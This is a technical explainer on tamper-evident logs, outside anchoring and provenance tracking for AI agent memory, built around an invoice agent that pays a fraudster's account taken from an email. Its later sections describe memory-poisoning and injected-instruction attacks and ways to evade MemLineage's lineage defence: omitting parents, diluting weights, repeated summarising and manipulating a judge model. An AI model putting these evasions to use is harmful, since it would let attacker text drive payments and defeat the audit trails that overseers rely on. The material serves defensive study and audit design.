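| Consolidate | Identifiers and hashes of the entries that went in and came out | Accounts 4471 and 9052 become one entry |
| Delete | Identifier, who ordered it and why | The owner removes the merged entry in August |

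The log should also cover changes to retrieval weights, which affect how readily the system retrieves a memory entry. If someone raised the weight of the entry with the fraudulent account, the agent might start using it even though the text had not changed. *MutMem* concentrates on signed changes to these weights.

Consolidation needs the most detailed log entries because it discards information. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a record for a similar step, in which a harness shortens a long transcript. The log records which identifiers and fixed constraints each pass kept or dropped, along with a hash of the full transcript. Storing the transcript separately keeps the log small (a cited 512 bytes per event for hash-chained logs), but the hash can't restore a transcript that the operator has lost. An inspector can only use it to confirm that a surviving copy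 matches the original.

An operator must also choose how much one tree covers. *MemMark* (2026), a method for tracing how an agent's memory developed, builds a separate tree for each session and stores an inclusion proof with every record. If some records go missing, an inspector can still check the remaining records against the session's signed root. With separate trees, a whole session could disappear unnoticed, so the operator would also need a log of the session roots.

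### What a successful check proves

If an inspector has obtained the June and August checkpoints from a trustworthy outside source, and the proofs above all verify, the inspector knows that the warning was in the log, in exactly those words and at that position, when each checkpoint was made. The inspector also knows that nobody changed, removed or reordered the first three entries, or inserted others among them, between the two checkpoints. The proofs don't show that the entries were true, or that the harness logged everything that happened. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another design for agent logs, excludes completeness from its goals. *Mandato* states that an auditor can verify completeness, but its chain can only establish that no logged entry is missing.

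Even the narrower conclusion depends on who holds the signing keys. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026), which concerns signed human decisions about halted agents, treats key theft as something a signature cannot defend against. If two people must sign, stealing one key is not enough to forge a decision. Fernandez also requires a fixed rule for converting each record into bytes before signing, because two programs that order the same fields differently would calculate different hashes and might report tampering where there was none.

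A log proves the order in which the harness recorded events but not when it recorded them, so the time needs separate evidence. A harness could write an entry in August and date it 12 June. *Mandato* has an outside authority timestamp its checkpoints. If the warning is missing from a checkpoint stamped on 11 June and present in one stamped on 13 June, the harness logged it between those dates, whatever date the entry carries. Timestamps also limit the damage from a stolen key. Fernandez's system continues to accept records signed before the owner cancelled the key, so a thief might try to backdate a forgery, but the checkpoints from that period would not contain it.

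The checkpoints must be outside the operator's control, recent enough to cover the disputed entry, and the same for everyone who receives them. Someone must also check them, because, as Crosby and Wallach argue, an operator that knows nobody will ever audit a particular checkpoint can alter the entries that only that checkpoint protects. An auditor does not need to examine every checkpoint, because random checks will probably catch an operator that tampers regularly. A single alteration, such as the edit to Alder's warning, is easier to miss unless a later audit compares the right checkpoints.

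## Outside witnesses and the example of Certificate Transparency

A checkpoint protects a log only if everyone who relies on the log has the same checkpoint. Suppose the furniture maker's insurance covers employees' mistakes. In August the owner wants to show the insurer a log in which an employee dismissed the warning about Alder's new bank details, and to show the bank a log without the warning. The owner can keep two logs that share the entry of 3 March and differ from 12 June onwards, each with its own Merkle tree and signed checkpoints. Inclusion and consistency proofs work within each log, so the bank and the insurer could both run every check described so far and find nothing wrong. They would discover the discrepancy only if they compared checkpoints.

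Engineers call this a split view, or equivocation. *Agent Flight Recorder* tested for it by creating ten alternative versions of a 10,000-event log, each branching off at a different position. Checking each log by itself exposed none of the ten, because every version was internally consistent. The verifier caught all ten when the system had published the original log's checkpoints on a blockchain.

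Other outside parties could do the same job, as long as the bank and the insurer both consult them. Website security has relied on such parties since 2013, and its record gives some idea of what they could do for agent memory.

### How Certificate Transparency works

When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's domain name to its public key. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these files after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Browsers trust many authorities, and any of them can issue a certificate for any domain. In July 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued more than 500 fake certificates, which someone used to intercept traffic from Iran. According to *Our Story*, the Certificate Transparency project's own history, this and similar attacks led to a system of public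 logs, and Google launched the first log in March 2013.

1. The certificate authority sends a preliminary version of the certificate to at least two public logs, which independent organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate to its Merkle tree, typically within 24 hours.
3. The authority attaches these promises to the finished certificate.
4. The browser looks for the promises when it connects to the site, and refuses the connection if they are missing.
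5. Monitors read new log entries and alert domain owners to certificates for their domains.
6. Auditors check that each log has added what it promised to add and shows everyone the same history.

The promise is a compromise between speed and proof. Authorities issue certificates in seconds, and as the blog Educated Guesswork explains, a site whose certificate had expired could not wait up to 24 hours for a log to update. An agent that pays invoices would similarly have to choose between waiting for a witness and acting on a promise.

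Browser makers introduced the requirement gradually, because enforcing it everywhere at once would have broken many websites. Chrome began in 2015 with certificates that require stricter identity checks. It extended the rule to all certificates issued after 30 April 2018, and Apple followed that October. Firefox added the requirement to its desktop version in 2025.

TechnologyChecker's *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) cites Cloudflare data showing that Certificate Transparency logs recorded 10.94 billion certificates in the first quarter of 2026. SSLMate, a company that monitors the logs, needs a 51-terabyte database to hold their contents, according to *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*.

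### What the logs have caught and missed

Public logs have exposed misconduct that certificate authorities had not disclosed. They showed that WoSign, a Chinese authority, had backdated certificates, and that Symantec had issued thousands improperly. Browser makers stopped trusting both. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports a more recent case, in which hijackers took over the country domains of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa, and the logs revealed 32 unauthorised certificates.

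Evidence can also sit in a public log for a long time before anyone acts on it. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes such a case. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up websites. Fina said it had entered the wrong address during testing. All twelve certificates went into public logs, but Cloudflare, an internet company that runs both a log and a monitoring service, missed them for more than 18 months, until outsiders raised the alarm in September 2025. Cloudflare's software did not send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses, and the company had left alerts off for some of its domains because there were too many alerts to review. It then misfiled the first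 two reports it received.

Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, but it called the detection lucky. Most software that connects to 1.1.1.1 doesn't require certificates to be logged, so an attacker could have used an unlogged one.

A more serious incident in October 2026 showed how much depends on that requirement. The certificate authority eMudhra had generated eight of its signing keys so badly that anyone could work them out and impersonate any website. Tsai (2026), in *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, quotes an Ars Technica report that the secret keys were numbers such as 4 and 56, whereas a proper key would have up to 116 digits. The keys had been exposed since April 2025. A public notice with the same title, *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), says that the logs contain no certificates from those keys for that period, and concludes that nobody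 could have attacked users of Chrome, Firefox, Edge or Safari. Those browsers would have rejected an unlogged certificate. Software without that rule could have accepted one, so the absence of logged certificates does not rule out attacks on its users.

Chrome has tried to narrow this gap by requiring certificate authorities to log all their website-type certificates by 15 June 2026, including those not meant for browsers, according to the certificate authority DigiCert. The policy won't stop a thief with a stolen key from issuing unlogged certificates, so other software still needs to refuse them.

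The logs also fail. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025 and classed 16 as fatal. In six cases the log never added certificates it had promised to add. In four it published inconsistent checkpoints, which look the same as a split view to an outside observer. None of the four appears to have been deliberate. Izenpe, a Spanish operator, reused its log's signing key for a test system in 2016 and lost its place as a log operator. In 2017 Venafi's log produced conflicting checkpoints during an automatic data restoration, the company reported (Topletz, 2017, *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*). The other two cases of inconsistent checkpoints came from a test log that its operator had connected to a live database.

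Ayer recommends that a log sign its promise only after it has stored the new checkpoint. A witness for agent records should follow the same rule, even though the agent would wait a little longer for its receipt. Browser makers are working on Merkle Tree Certificates, a design that combines the certificate with the log. *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates* (Ristić, 2026) reports that Google plans to have them in production by the end of 2027.

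### Applying the model to agent memory

Agent memory starts without the advantages that make Certificate Transparency work. Certificates are public, domain owners have a reason to look for false ones, and browsers reject any that aren't logged.

The furniture maker can't publish its suppliers' bank details. It could publish a hash of each entry instead, but a hash doesn't always hide short or predictable text. A British account number has eight digits, so a computer can hash all 100 million possibilities to find the match. Rampalli (2026), in *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules*, warns of such attacks and recommends mixing a random value into the data before hashing it. Publishing only the root of the Merkle tree reveals even less. In either case, a stranger could check whether the furniture maker had rewritten its log but could not see that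 the account in the June entry belonged to a fraudster. In a certificate log, by contrast, a reader can see the domain name and ask its owner about the certificate.

Some memory entries do have someone outside the business with a reason to check them. Alder knows its own bank details, so it could have objected in June if the furniture maker's software had notified it, at an address already on file, whenever the agent saved new ones. Such notices would work for entries about an identifiable outside party who has something to lose. Nobody outside the business has a similar reason to check the agent's summary of last month's work or its note on how the owner likes reports formatted. Cloudflare's lapse also suggests that Alder might ignore the notices if it received hundreds of them.

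The largest gap is that agent memory has no equivalent of the browser, which rejects certificates that haven't been logged. The bank accepted the 3 July payment because the agent had valid credentials, and it would have done so whether or not the agent's memory was logged. An investigator who finds no record of a payment instruction therefore can't infer that the agent never sent one, whereas the eMudhra investigators could infer from the logs that no one had attacked Chrome's users.

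### Who could refuse an unlogged agent

An organisation can fill the browser's role only if it controls access to something the agent needs and can check a proof before granting that access. Payment networks and banks fit best because they already decide whether each transaction goes through and have a financial reason to want evidence when a customer disputes one.

Early versions of the necessary records exist. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which creates records of the limits a user approved and of what each party to a purchase saw. Luitel also proposes that the company providing the agent sign a record of the user's limits, that the retailer check that record at checkout, and that every company involved keep a tamper-evident log with the same task reference. AP2 does not settle who bears a loss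 or how long companies must keep the evidence.

These records cover what the user authorised, so a rule about memory would need an extra check. For payments to a new account, the furniture maker's bank could require a receipt showing that an outside witness had registered the memory entry containing the account number. The July payment would have passed this check, because the agent did save the fraudster's details on 12 June. The check would not have stopped the fraud, but it would have given the bank reliable evidence for the later dispute. The bank could apply the rule to large transfers first, much as Chrome started with one class of certificate.

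The case for other gatekeepers is more speculative. An app store could refuse to list agents that don't register their checkpoints, but it would check the product, not each action, and a business that runs an agent on its own server may never use a store. An insurer could require outside checkpoints for cover. It would normally examine them only after a loss, but the threat of an unpaid claim might make the owner keep them. A model provider that keeps its own copy of model calls could refuse to serve an unregistered agent, but it might lose customers to a competitor.

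Regulators can set conditions for all of these parties but rarely take part in individual transactions. In the United States, a Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents that act for users under delegated authority to keep real-time records, and would direct the standards agency NIST to identify or develop standards for auditable records. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require evidence linking different companies' records, so in a dispute over the July payment, the bank's and the furniture maker's records might each be accurate and still not fit together.

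### Ways to anchor a private log

Even without a gatekeeper, an operator can voluntarily anchor its log by giving checkpoints to an outside party, so that the operator can't quietly replace them later. Anchoring methods differ in whether they prevent a split view.

| Method | What the outside party does | Can the operator keep two histories? | What the parties must agree on in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
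| Trusted timestamp (RFC 3161) | Signs a checkpoint's hash together with the time | Yes, if it has both stamped as it goes along | Which timestamping authority to trust |
| EU qualified timestamp | Does the same under EU rules for trust services | Yes, in the same way | Little within the EU, where the law gives the stamp its effect |
| Countersigning witnesses | Check that each checkpoint extends the last one, then sign it | Only with the help of enough witnesses | Who the witnesses are and how many must sign |
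| SCITT transparency service | Adds a signed statement to its own log and returns a receipt | Both would be in the service's log for an auditor to find | Which service to use |
| Blockchain | Stores the checkpoint on a public ledger | Both would be public | Which blockchain account belongs to the operator |

Trusted timestamps are the simplest option. The authority that issues them knows nothing about the log, so the owner could have both versions stamped. But the owner would have to start the second version in June, before anyone knew there would be a dispute, because a version invented in August could only get an August stamp. Timestamps therefore protect well against an owner who rewrites history after trouble starts, but poorly against one who plans ahead.

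*Mandato* uses ordinary timestamps as its baseline and plans to move to qualified ones, which come from providers that meet the EU's eIDAS rules on electronic signatures and similar services. Qualified timestamps give the same technical protection, but in EU member states they carry a legal presumption of integrity, so anyone who disputes one has to produce evidence against it. *Mandato* is still a design without measurements. It acknowledges that an operator could suppress entries before a checkpoint goes out, and suggests shorter intervals between checkpoints or co-signing.

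Countersigning witnesses deal with split views directly. Each witness keeps the latest checkpoint it has signed. When the furniture maker submits a new checkpoint, the witness requests a consistency proof and signs only if the proof shows that the new log extends the old one. An honest witness that has signed the log containing the warning will therefore refuse to sign a log without it. The witness sees only hashes, not the memory entries, so even a competitor could serve as a witness.

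Using several witnesses protects against one that is careless or corrupt. If there are n witnesses and a valid checkpoint needs k signatures, any two valid checkpoints share at least 2k − n signers. With five witnesses and four required signatures, at least three must have signed both versions of a split log, so the owner would need three dishonest witnesses. With three required signatures, one dishonest witness would be enough. The furniture maker's bank, insurer and accountant would be sensible choices, since the bank and the insurer would want different versions of the June events to be true.

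### SCITT and the drafts for AI agents

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). In June 2026 the group published *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* as a proposed standard, RFC 9943. The final draft (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2025) describes the design as a generalisation of Certificate Transparency. Someone signs a statement about a product, such as a software release, and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, applies its published admission policy, adds the statement to a log that it can't rewrite undetected, and returns a receipt. It must log the statement before releasing the receipt, which avoids the broken promises that Ayer counted.

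The statement can contain a hash in place of sensitive data, so the furniture maker could register its log's checkpoints without revealing their contents. The standard acknowledges that people can sign false statements, and that they can register some statements and withhold others. It therefore advises recipients to accept only signed statements for which they can find a receipt from a service they trust. Browsers apply the same rule to certificates, and SCITT leaves recipients to enforce it.

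Several people have proposed ways to use SCITT for AI agents, but none of the proposals is a standard. In late November 2026, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed three active working-group drafts, all about general matters such as receipt formats. It also listed 39 related documents that the group had not adopted, 15 of them with "agent" in the title. Anyone can submit an individual draft, which expires after six months unless its author renews it.

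One of the more developed proposals is Mih (2026), *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT*, an individual draft now at version 06. A capsule records one agent action and its outcome: executed, blocked, denied, failed or timed out. It distinguishes an action the agent sent from one whose result somebody observed. On 3 July the furniture maker's software might first record that the agent had sent the payment instruction, and could mark the payment as confirmed only by including a hash of the bank's response. Refusals get capsules too, because a record containing only successes can't show that a safeguard ever worked.

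To anchor a capsule, someone registers its 32-byte identifier with a transparency service and gets a receipt. Mih notes that a valid signature on a capsule proves who held the key, but the verifier must separately establish whether that person had authority to sign.

A capsule records what the agent did but not why. Rampalli's individual draft from July 2026 adds a reference to the agent's authorisation and a hash that commits to the state of its memory. It can also carry the operator's claim that the agent relied on no memory entries that the system had quarantined as untrustworthy. A verifier would need access to the memory records to test that claim for the Alder payment, and would otherwise have to rely on the operator's word. The draft also treats the two anchors separately, so an operator can't claim that its memory is anchored just because it has registered the capsule.

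Both drafts are too unsettled for a regulator to rely on. Rampalli's draft was written for version 01 of Mih's. Version 06 accepts only the newest capsule format, so a verifier that follows that version can't check capsules in older formats. An operator that adopted Mih's format early could end up with records that current software rejects.

### Blockchain anchoring

Unlike most of these proposals, *Agent Flight Recorder* includes measurements. It groups events into batches, normally of 100, builds a Merkle tree for each batch and links the roots in a hash chain, so removing a whole batch would break the chain. For each batch, it puts only the 32-byte chain value and a hash of the previous one on the blockchain, which keeps the event contents private.

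The extra work is negligible for an agent. The median time to record an event was 47.6 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for a plain log, and storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. The abstract gives about 48 microseconds as the added time, but that is the total. About one event in a hundred took 30 milliseconds because it completed a batch and the software had to sign a blockchain transaction, which a live system could do in the background.

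Fees depend mainly on which blockchain is used. The researchers measured the computing charge for 100 transactions on a test network, then projected prices for Ethereum and for a layer-2 network, a cheaper system that settles its transactions on Ethereum. The table shows the cost of anchoring 100,000 events. The exposure time assumes one event per second.

| Events per batch | Time during which an intruder could alter unanchored entries | Ethereum | Layer-2 network |
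|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

At these prices, one checkpoint a day would cost the furniture maker about $2,500 a year on Ethereum and less than $1 on the layer-2 network. Both figures would change with network fees and the price of ether, which the researchers put at $2,500.

Cost is therefore no obstacle, but the furniture maker may not need a blockchain. *Agent Flight Recorder* compared its method with timestamps and transparency logs only in theory, and it concedes that the alternatives may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor. The furniture maker and its bank could name a witness in their contract. A blockchain has a clearer advantage in disputes between strangers, such as two companies whose agents dealt with each other without a prior agreement.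 Even then, the operator must have announced its blockchain account beforehand. Otherwise, it could publish different histories from different accounts and later disown one.

An operator can also delay anchoring while it decides what the log should contain. Because the blockchain is public, anyone who knows the schedule can spot a late checkpoint, but only if they are watching for it.

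## Recording where each memory came from

With an anchored log, the furniture maker can prove that its agent saved the account ending 9052 on 12 June and that nobody has changed the entry since, but not where the agent got the number. To find that out, an investigator needs the entry's provenance (who or what produced it, when, and from which source) and its lineage (the chain of earlier entries and sources behind it). Standards for recording this information have existed since 2013, but they don't cover how to tell which sources a model actually used.

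### A standard vocabulary

The most widely adopted standard is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, set out its three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file or an email. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so the furniture maker counts as an agent here too. In PROV's notation, the June memory entry could look like this, with "ex:" marking names invented for the example:

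```
entity(ex:email_12_june)
entity(ex:memory_9052)
activity(ex:save_memory)
agent(ex:invoice_agent, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
agent(ex:furniture_maker, [prov:type='prov:Organization'])

used(ex:save_memory, ex:email_12_june)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:memory_9052, ex:save_memory, 2026-06-12T09:14:00)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:save_memory, ex:invoice_agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:invoice_agent, ex:furniture_maker)
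wasDerivedFrom(ex:memory_9052, ex:email_12_june)
```

The first five lines list what was involved. The next four record that the saving process used the email and produced the entry at 9:14, and that the invoice agent ran the process on the furniture maker's behalf. The last line records that the entry came from the email. Two more "was derived from" lines would connect the merged entry of 30 June to the March and June entries, so an investigator could trace it back to the fraudster's email.

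The "was derived from" line is a stronger claim than the others because derivation requires some influence as well as use. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it. The painter used the paint while producing the painting, but the painting doesn't derive from it. PROV doesn't specify how to detect influence, and it treats derivation as "determined by unspecified means".

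PROV can also record where the provenance records themselves came from. It groups provenance statements into named sets called bundles, each with its own author and date, so an investigator could keep the harness's account of the July payment separate from the bank's and see who produced each. Software can check a PROV record for some impossibilities, such as an agent using an entry after its deletion, but these checks would not catch a record that named the wrong email.

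### Adding prompts and signatures

PROV predates today's AI agents and has no specific terms for a prompt or a model's response. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds terms for both, and for model calls and tool use. A wrapper around the model records the prompt, the response and the model's settings at every call, so the record doesn't depend on a description the model generates afterward.

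They tried this on a workflow that imitates metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For every printed layer, an agent chooses between scored control options, and its choice feeds into the next decision, so one error can affect the rest of the part. A user who finds a suspicious decision can retrieve the prompt and response behind it, trace the inputs back to the sensor data, and list the later decisions it affected. In the Alder case, the owner could use the same searches to trace the July payment back to the email, then find other entries and payments that depended on that email.

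Souza and colleagues demonstrate these searches but don't measure their accuracy. The links show what information the agent had available when it made each decision, some of which may not have affected the decision. When a user asks for the reasoning behind a decision, the system returns the model's response, which is the model's own account of its reasoning.

C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for labelling media, defines Content Credentials, which are signed records that accompany a photograph, video or document. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explains how such a record can list the "ingredients" of an AI-generated file, including the prompts and reference images given to the model. The record identifies each ingredient by its hash, and a memory system could list its inputs in the same way.

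A signed list can still be false. If an ingredient has no credentials of its own, the signer may simply declare whether AI produced it. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, limits validation to whether the statements belong to the file, are correctly formed and haven't been tampered with. A fraudster could therefore attach valid credentials to a forged invoice. The credentials would help the furniture maker only if its software also checked that the signing key belonged to Alder.

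### Why lineage has to be estimated

When an ordinary program copies an account number from an invoice to a spreadsheet, it follows an instruction that specifies both places, so software can record the link exactly. In a language model, any part of the prompt can affect any word of the output. The harness can record exactly what was in the prompt, but no program records which parts shaped the result. If the agent condenses 40 memory entries into one paragraph, the log can list all 40, but somebody has to estimate which ones produced the sentence about Alder.

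Exact strings are easier to trace. If "9052" appears in the June email and nowhere else in the prompt, a text search will find the likely source. The search won't help with a paraphrase such as "Alder recently changed banks", or with a fact that appears in several places.

Finding the source also doesn't show whether the agent should have believed it. Wang and colleagues distinguish between material that influenced an output and evidence that supports it. The June email influenced the payment but gave no good reason to think Alder had changed banks. When a record shows that content flowed from a source to a claim, but nobody has established whether the source supports the claim, they mark the connection only as a "candidate". An investigator needs to trace influence to find what caused the payment, and to assess support to judge whether relying on the email was reasonable.

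### How MemLineage passes on a warning

MemLineage, which Ouyang and Hou published in May 2026, uses estimated lineage to stop an agent from acting on text derived from an untrusted source. Each signed record carries one of four numbered trust levels, with higher numbers indicating less safe records.

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Trusted, such as an instruction from the user |
| 1 | Derived from trusted material |
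| 2 | Derived from untrusted material |
| 3 | External, such as a web page or a stranger's document |

The signature covers the level, so relabelling the fraudster's entry as trusted would require the writer's key.

Each record also lists its parent entries, which links the entries into a derivation graph. Entry p is linked to entry c if p was in the prompt when the model wrote c. By default, the software treats the results of the most recent search as the parents of the next entry, so the agent doesn't have to declare them. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 that estimates how much p influenced c. Ouyang and Hou describe three ways to set this weight.

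- **Uniform weights.** Every entry in the prompt gets a weight of 1. This costs nothing and doesn't miss any input that the software recorded, but it also counts entries that played no part, like the painter's unused paint.
- **A second model as judge.** Another model reads the new entry and scores the influence of each possible parent. This can remove irrelevant parents, but it needs an extra model call for every entry saved, and the judge has to read text that an attacker may have written.
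- **Attention.** The software adds up the attention that the model gave to each parent while writing. Attention values are numbers inside the model that control how strongly it draws on each earlier piece of text. Most commercial services don't expose them, and Ouyang and Hou report no results for this method.

The new entry takes its trust level from its parents:

trust(c) = the maximum of trust(p) over all parents p whose weight w(p, c) is greater than τ

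The operator chooses the threshold τ (tau). Suppose the model writes "Alder: monthly supplier, pay to account ending 9052" from two entries. One is the owner's note that Alder invoices monthly, with a trust level of 0 and a weight of 0.6. The other is the June entry, with a trust level of 3 and a weight of 0.8. If τ is 0.3, both parents count, and the new entry gets the higher level, 3. Adding more trusted parents would not change that. But if the judge had given the June entry a weight of 0.2, only the owner's note would count, and the new entry would get level 0.

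Before the agent makes a payment or takes another sensitive action, MemLineage checks the levels of the entries that contain the details of that action. If one of them is at level 2 or 3, the software can block the action or ask the user. The agent can still read those entries and use them to answer questions.

Ouyang and Hou prove that if a chain starts with an untrusted entry and every link in it has a weight above τ, the last entry is also untrusted, because each entry's level is at least as high as its parent's. The proof doesn't guarantee that the weights will stay above τ.

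The agent might summarise the June email, later summarise that summary, and so on. Ouyang and Hou model a judge whose first weight is 0.9 and each later weight is 30% lower than the one before, so the weight at step k is 0.9 × 0.7^(k−1).

| Step | Weight | Does the warning survive if τ = 0.3? | Does it survive if τ = 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.63 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.441 | Yes | Yes |
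| 4 | 0.309 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.216 | No | Yes |

With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth summary has no parent that counts, so MemLineage gives it level 0 and the agent may pay the fraudster. With a threshold of 0.2, the warning is kept at the fifth step but would be lost at the sixth, where the weight is 0.151. A lower threshold is therefore safer, and an operator who tested only single summaries could easily set it too high. With uniform weights, the warning is kept through any number of steps as long as the threshold is below 1.

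The 30% decline is an assumption. Ouyang and Hou call it realistic, but they used a scripted judge and did not measure how a real model's scores change over a chain of summaries.

### Tests against attacks

The main tests are also scripted, with fixed attack text and an agent whose behaviour doesn't depend on a live model, so every repeat gives the same result. Ouyang and Hou compared three defences against three attacks, using uniform weights for the full system. Two of the attacks are modelled on AgentPoison and MemoryGraft. In the third, the attacker never writes to the memory store, but plants material in an outside document. The agent summarises it and signs the summary, which prompts a harmful action in a later session. In the table, 1 means the attack succeeded and 0 means it failed.

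| Defence | Entry planted with a trigger (AgentPoison) | False past experience (MemoryGraft) | Document that the agent summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Signatures only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| MemLineage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These results show that the mechanism works as designed when the software has recorded the right parents, but not how often it would stop an attacker who adapts to it.

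A smaller set of trials used live models. The agent summarised an outside vendor's document in one session and recalled only the summary in the next, where the attack called for a sensitive action. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Trials with each defence | Attack success with no defence | Attack success with MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 20 | 25% (11% to 47%) | 0% (0% to 16%) |
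| GPT-5.4 mini | 10 | 20% (6% to 51%) | 0% (0% to 28%) |

The intervals overlap for both models, so the trials are too small to show how much MemLineage helped. A third model, GPT-5.2, never attempted the action under any defence, so its results provide no evidence either way. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Ouyang and Hou also tested the final check on six banking scenarios from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material that an agent reads. With no defence, the attack succeeded in one scenario. When the researchers made the agent treat instructions in tool outputs as trustworthy, the attack succeeded in all six, both with no defence and with signatures only. MemLineage stopped it every time. AgentDojo has no memory that lasts between sessions, so these runs tested only whether the software blocks a payment based on text already labelled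 as untrusted, not whether the label would remain after months of summarising.

### Effects on legitimate work

A defence could stop every attack by blocking everything, so Ouyang and Hou also scripted four harmless tasks. MemLineage allowed all four. A simpler defence that prevented the agent from recalling memories also stopped the attacks, but blocked all four tasks.

They then tested 13 cases in which the user wanted a legitimate action but the prompt mixed trusted and untrusted material. A defence that blocked sensitive actions whenever the prompt contained untrusted text allowed none of the 13. Checking the source of each detail separately allowed nine and still kept out every value the attacker had supplied. For example, if an attacker had changed the account number on a payment, the software could replace it with the number from a trusted bill. If it had only outside evidence, it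 refused the payment.

That last case is a problem for an agent that pays invoices. In the four harmless tasks, sensitive actions relied on trusted memories, and outside documents served only to answer questions. But the furniture maker's agent routinely gets its payment details from outside documents. The genuine account ending 4471 came from an emailed invoice, so MemLineage would put it at level 3, like the fraudster's account, and stop payments to both. Lineage can show that both numbers arrived by email, but not which of the two emails came from Alder.

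Someone would have to confirm Alder's account number once, perhaps by telephone, after which the software could trust it. In the AgentDojo tests, the trusted bill details came from the benchmark's own answers. Ouyang and Hou say a real system would need an equivalent, such as a list of verified contacts or invoice data direct from a bank. For the furniture maker, that list might prevent more fraud than the lineage record would, although the software would use the record to determine when to check the list.

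### Speed

Most of MemLineage's operations add very little delay. The median time was 214 microseconds to write an entry and 82 microseconds to verify one. Verifying and labelling eight retrieved entries took 718 microseconds, less than a thousandth of a second, while a model typically takes between a tenth of a second and a second to respond. Applying the trust rule to eight parents took about one microsecond. These figures exclude the second model, which acts as a judge. An operator that uses a judge would have to either wait for another model call whenever the agent saves an entry or score the entry later and leave it unlabelled until then.

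Producing inclusion proofs may become slow in larger logs. One proof took 16.4 microseconds with 16 entries and 298.7 with 256, an 18-fold increase. Ouyang and Hou describe the growth as logarithmic, but logarithmic growth would only have doubled the time, because the tree goes from four levels to eight. The measured time grew slightly faster than the number of entries, perhaps because the software recalculates the whole tree for each proof. At the same rate per entry, one proof from a log of a million entries would take more than a second. Better software should avoid this slowdown, since Crosby and Wallach produced thousands of proofs per second for recent entries in a much larger log.

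### Entries with no recorded parent

MemLineage treats an entry as fully trusted if it has no recorded parents or if none of its parents has a weight above the threshold. It does so because distrusting entries without parents would block legitimate instructions, such as the owner telling the agent to remember to pay the rent on the first of each month.

An attacker can exploit the default by removing the link to the untrusted source. Ouyang and Hou tested three ways to do this, again with scripts.

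- **Leaving out the parent.** The agent saved an entry without naming its source, and no recent search supplied one. The attack succeeded.
- **Diluting the parent's influence.** Harmless entries in the same prompt received high weights while the untrusted one received a low weight. With τ at 0.3, the attack succeeded when the untrusted parent had a weight of 0.2 and failed when it had 0.5.
- **Summarising repeatedly.** The attack failed after one step and succeeded after five, as in the chain above.

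An attacker might also write text that causes the judge to give a low score. To make this harder, Ouyang and Hou present the text to the judge as quoted data, tell the judge not to follow instructions in it, and cut each candidate to 2,000 bytes. But the judge then doesn't receive the rest of a long document, where the harmful instruction might be. If the judge can't be reached, the software assigns a low weight. Ouyang and Hou describe that as the safe outcome, but if the weight falls below τ, the default removes the warning.

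They offer a stricter setting for each attack. The software can refuse any sensitive action that relies on an entry with no parents, count every untrusted parent whose weight is above zero, or use a lower threshold for summaries of summaries. Each setting stopped the attack it targeted. The first setting also blocked one of the four harmless tasks, in which the user had saved an instruction directly. The owner would therefore have to confirm the rent payment when it fell due, or the software would have to record the owner's original message as a trusted parent.

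The other two settings blocked none of the harmless tasks, but those tasks used scripted or uniform weights. A real judge might give nearly every entry in the prompt a small positive score, and counting all those entries would then have much the same effect as using uniform weights.

No setting protects against a dishonest operator. Ouyang and Hou assume that attackers can't change the software or read its signing keys, but the furniture maker can do both. It could omit the June email from the list of parents and sign the result. An inspector would need a separate record of the prompt to discover the omission.

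A rule on lineage should therefore require operators to list everything in the prompt when the agent saved an entry. The harness can record that list directly, while the weights are only estimates. If the operator also keeps the listed material, an investigator can later re-estimate the weights with a better method. That would be impossible if the operator had kept only the parents above today's threshold.

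### What consolidation loses

Consolidation makes even that list less useful. When one process rewrites a large part of the memory store, as Anthropic's does, every new entry has many possible parents. With uniform weights, every entry would descend from everything the process had read. That record would be accurate, but it would barely narrow the search for the source of account 9052. One malicious email would also put the whole store at level 3.

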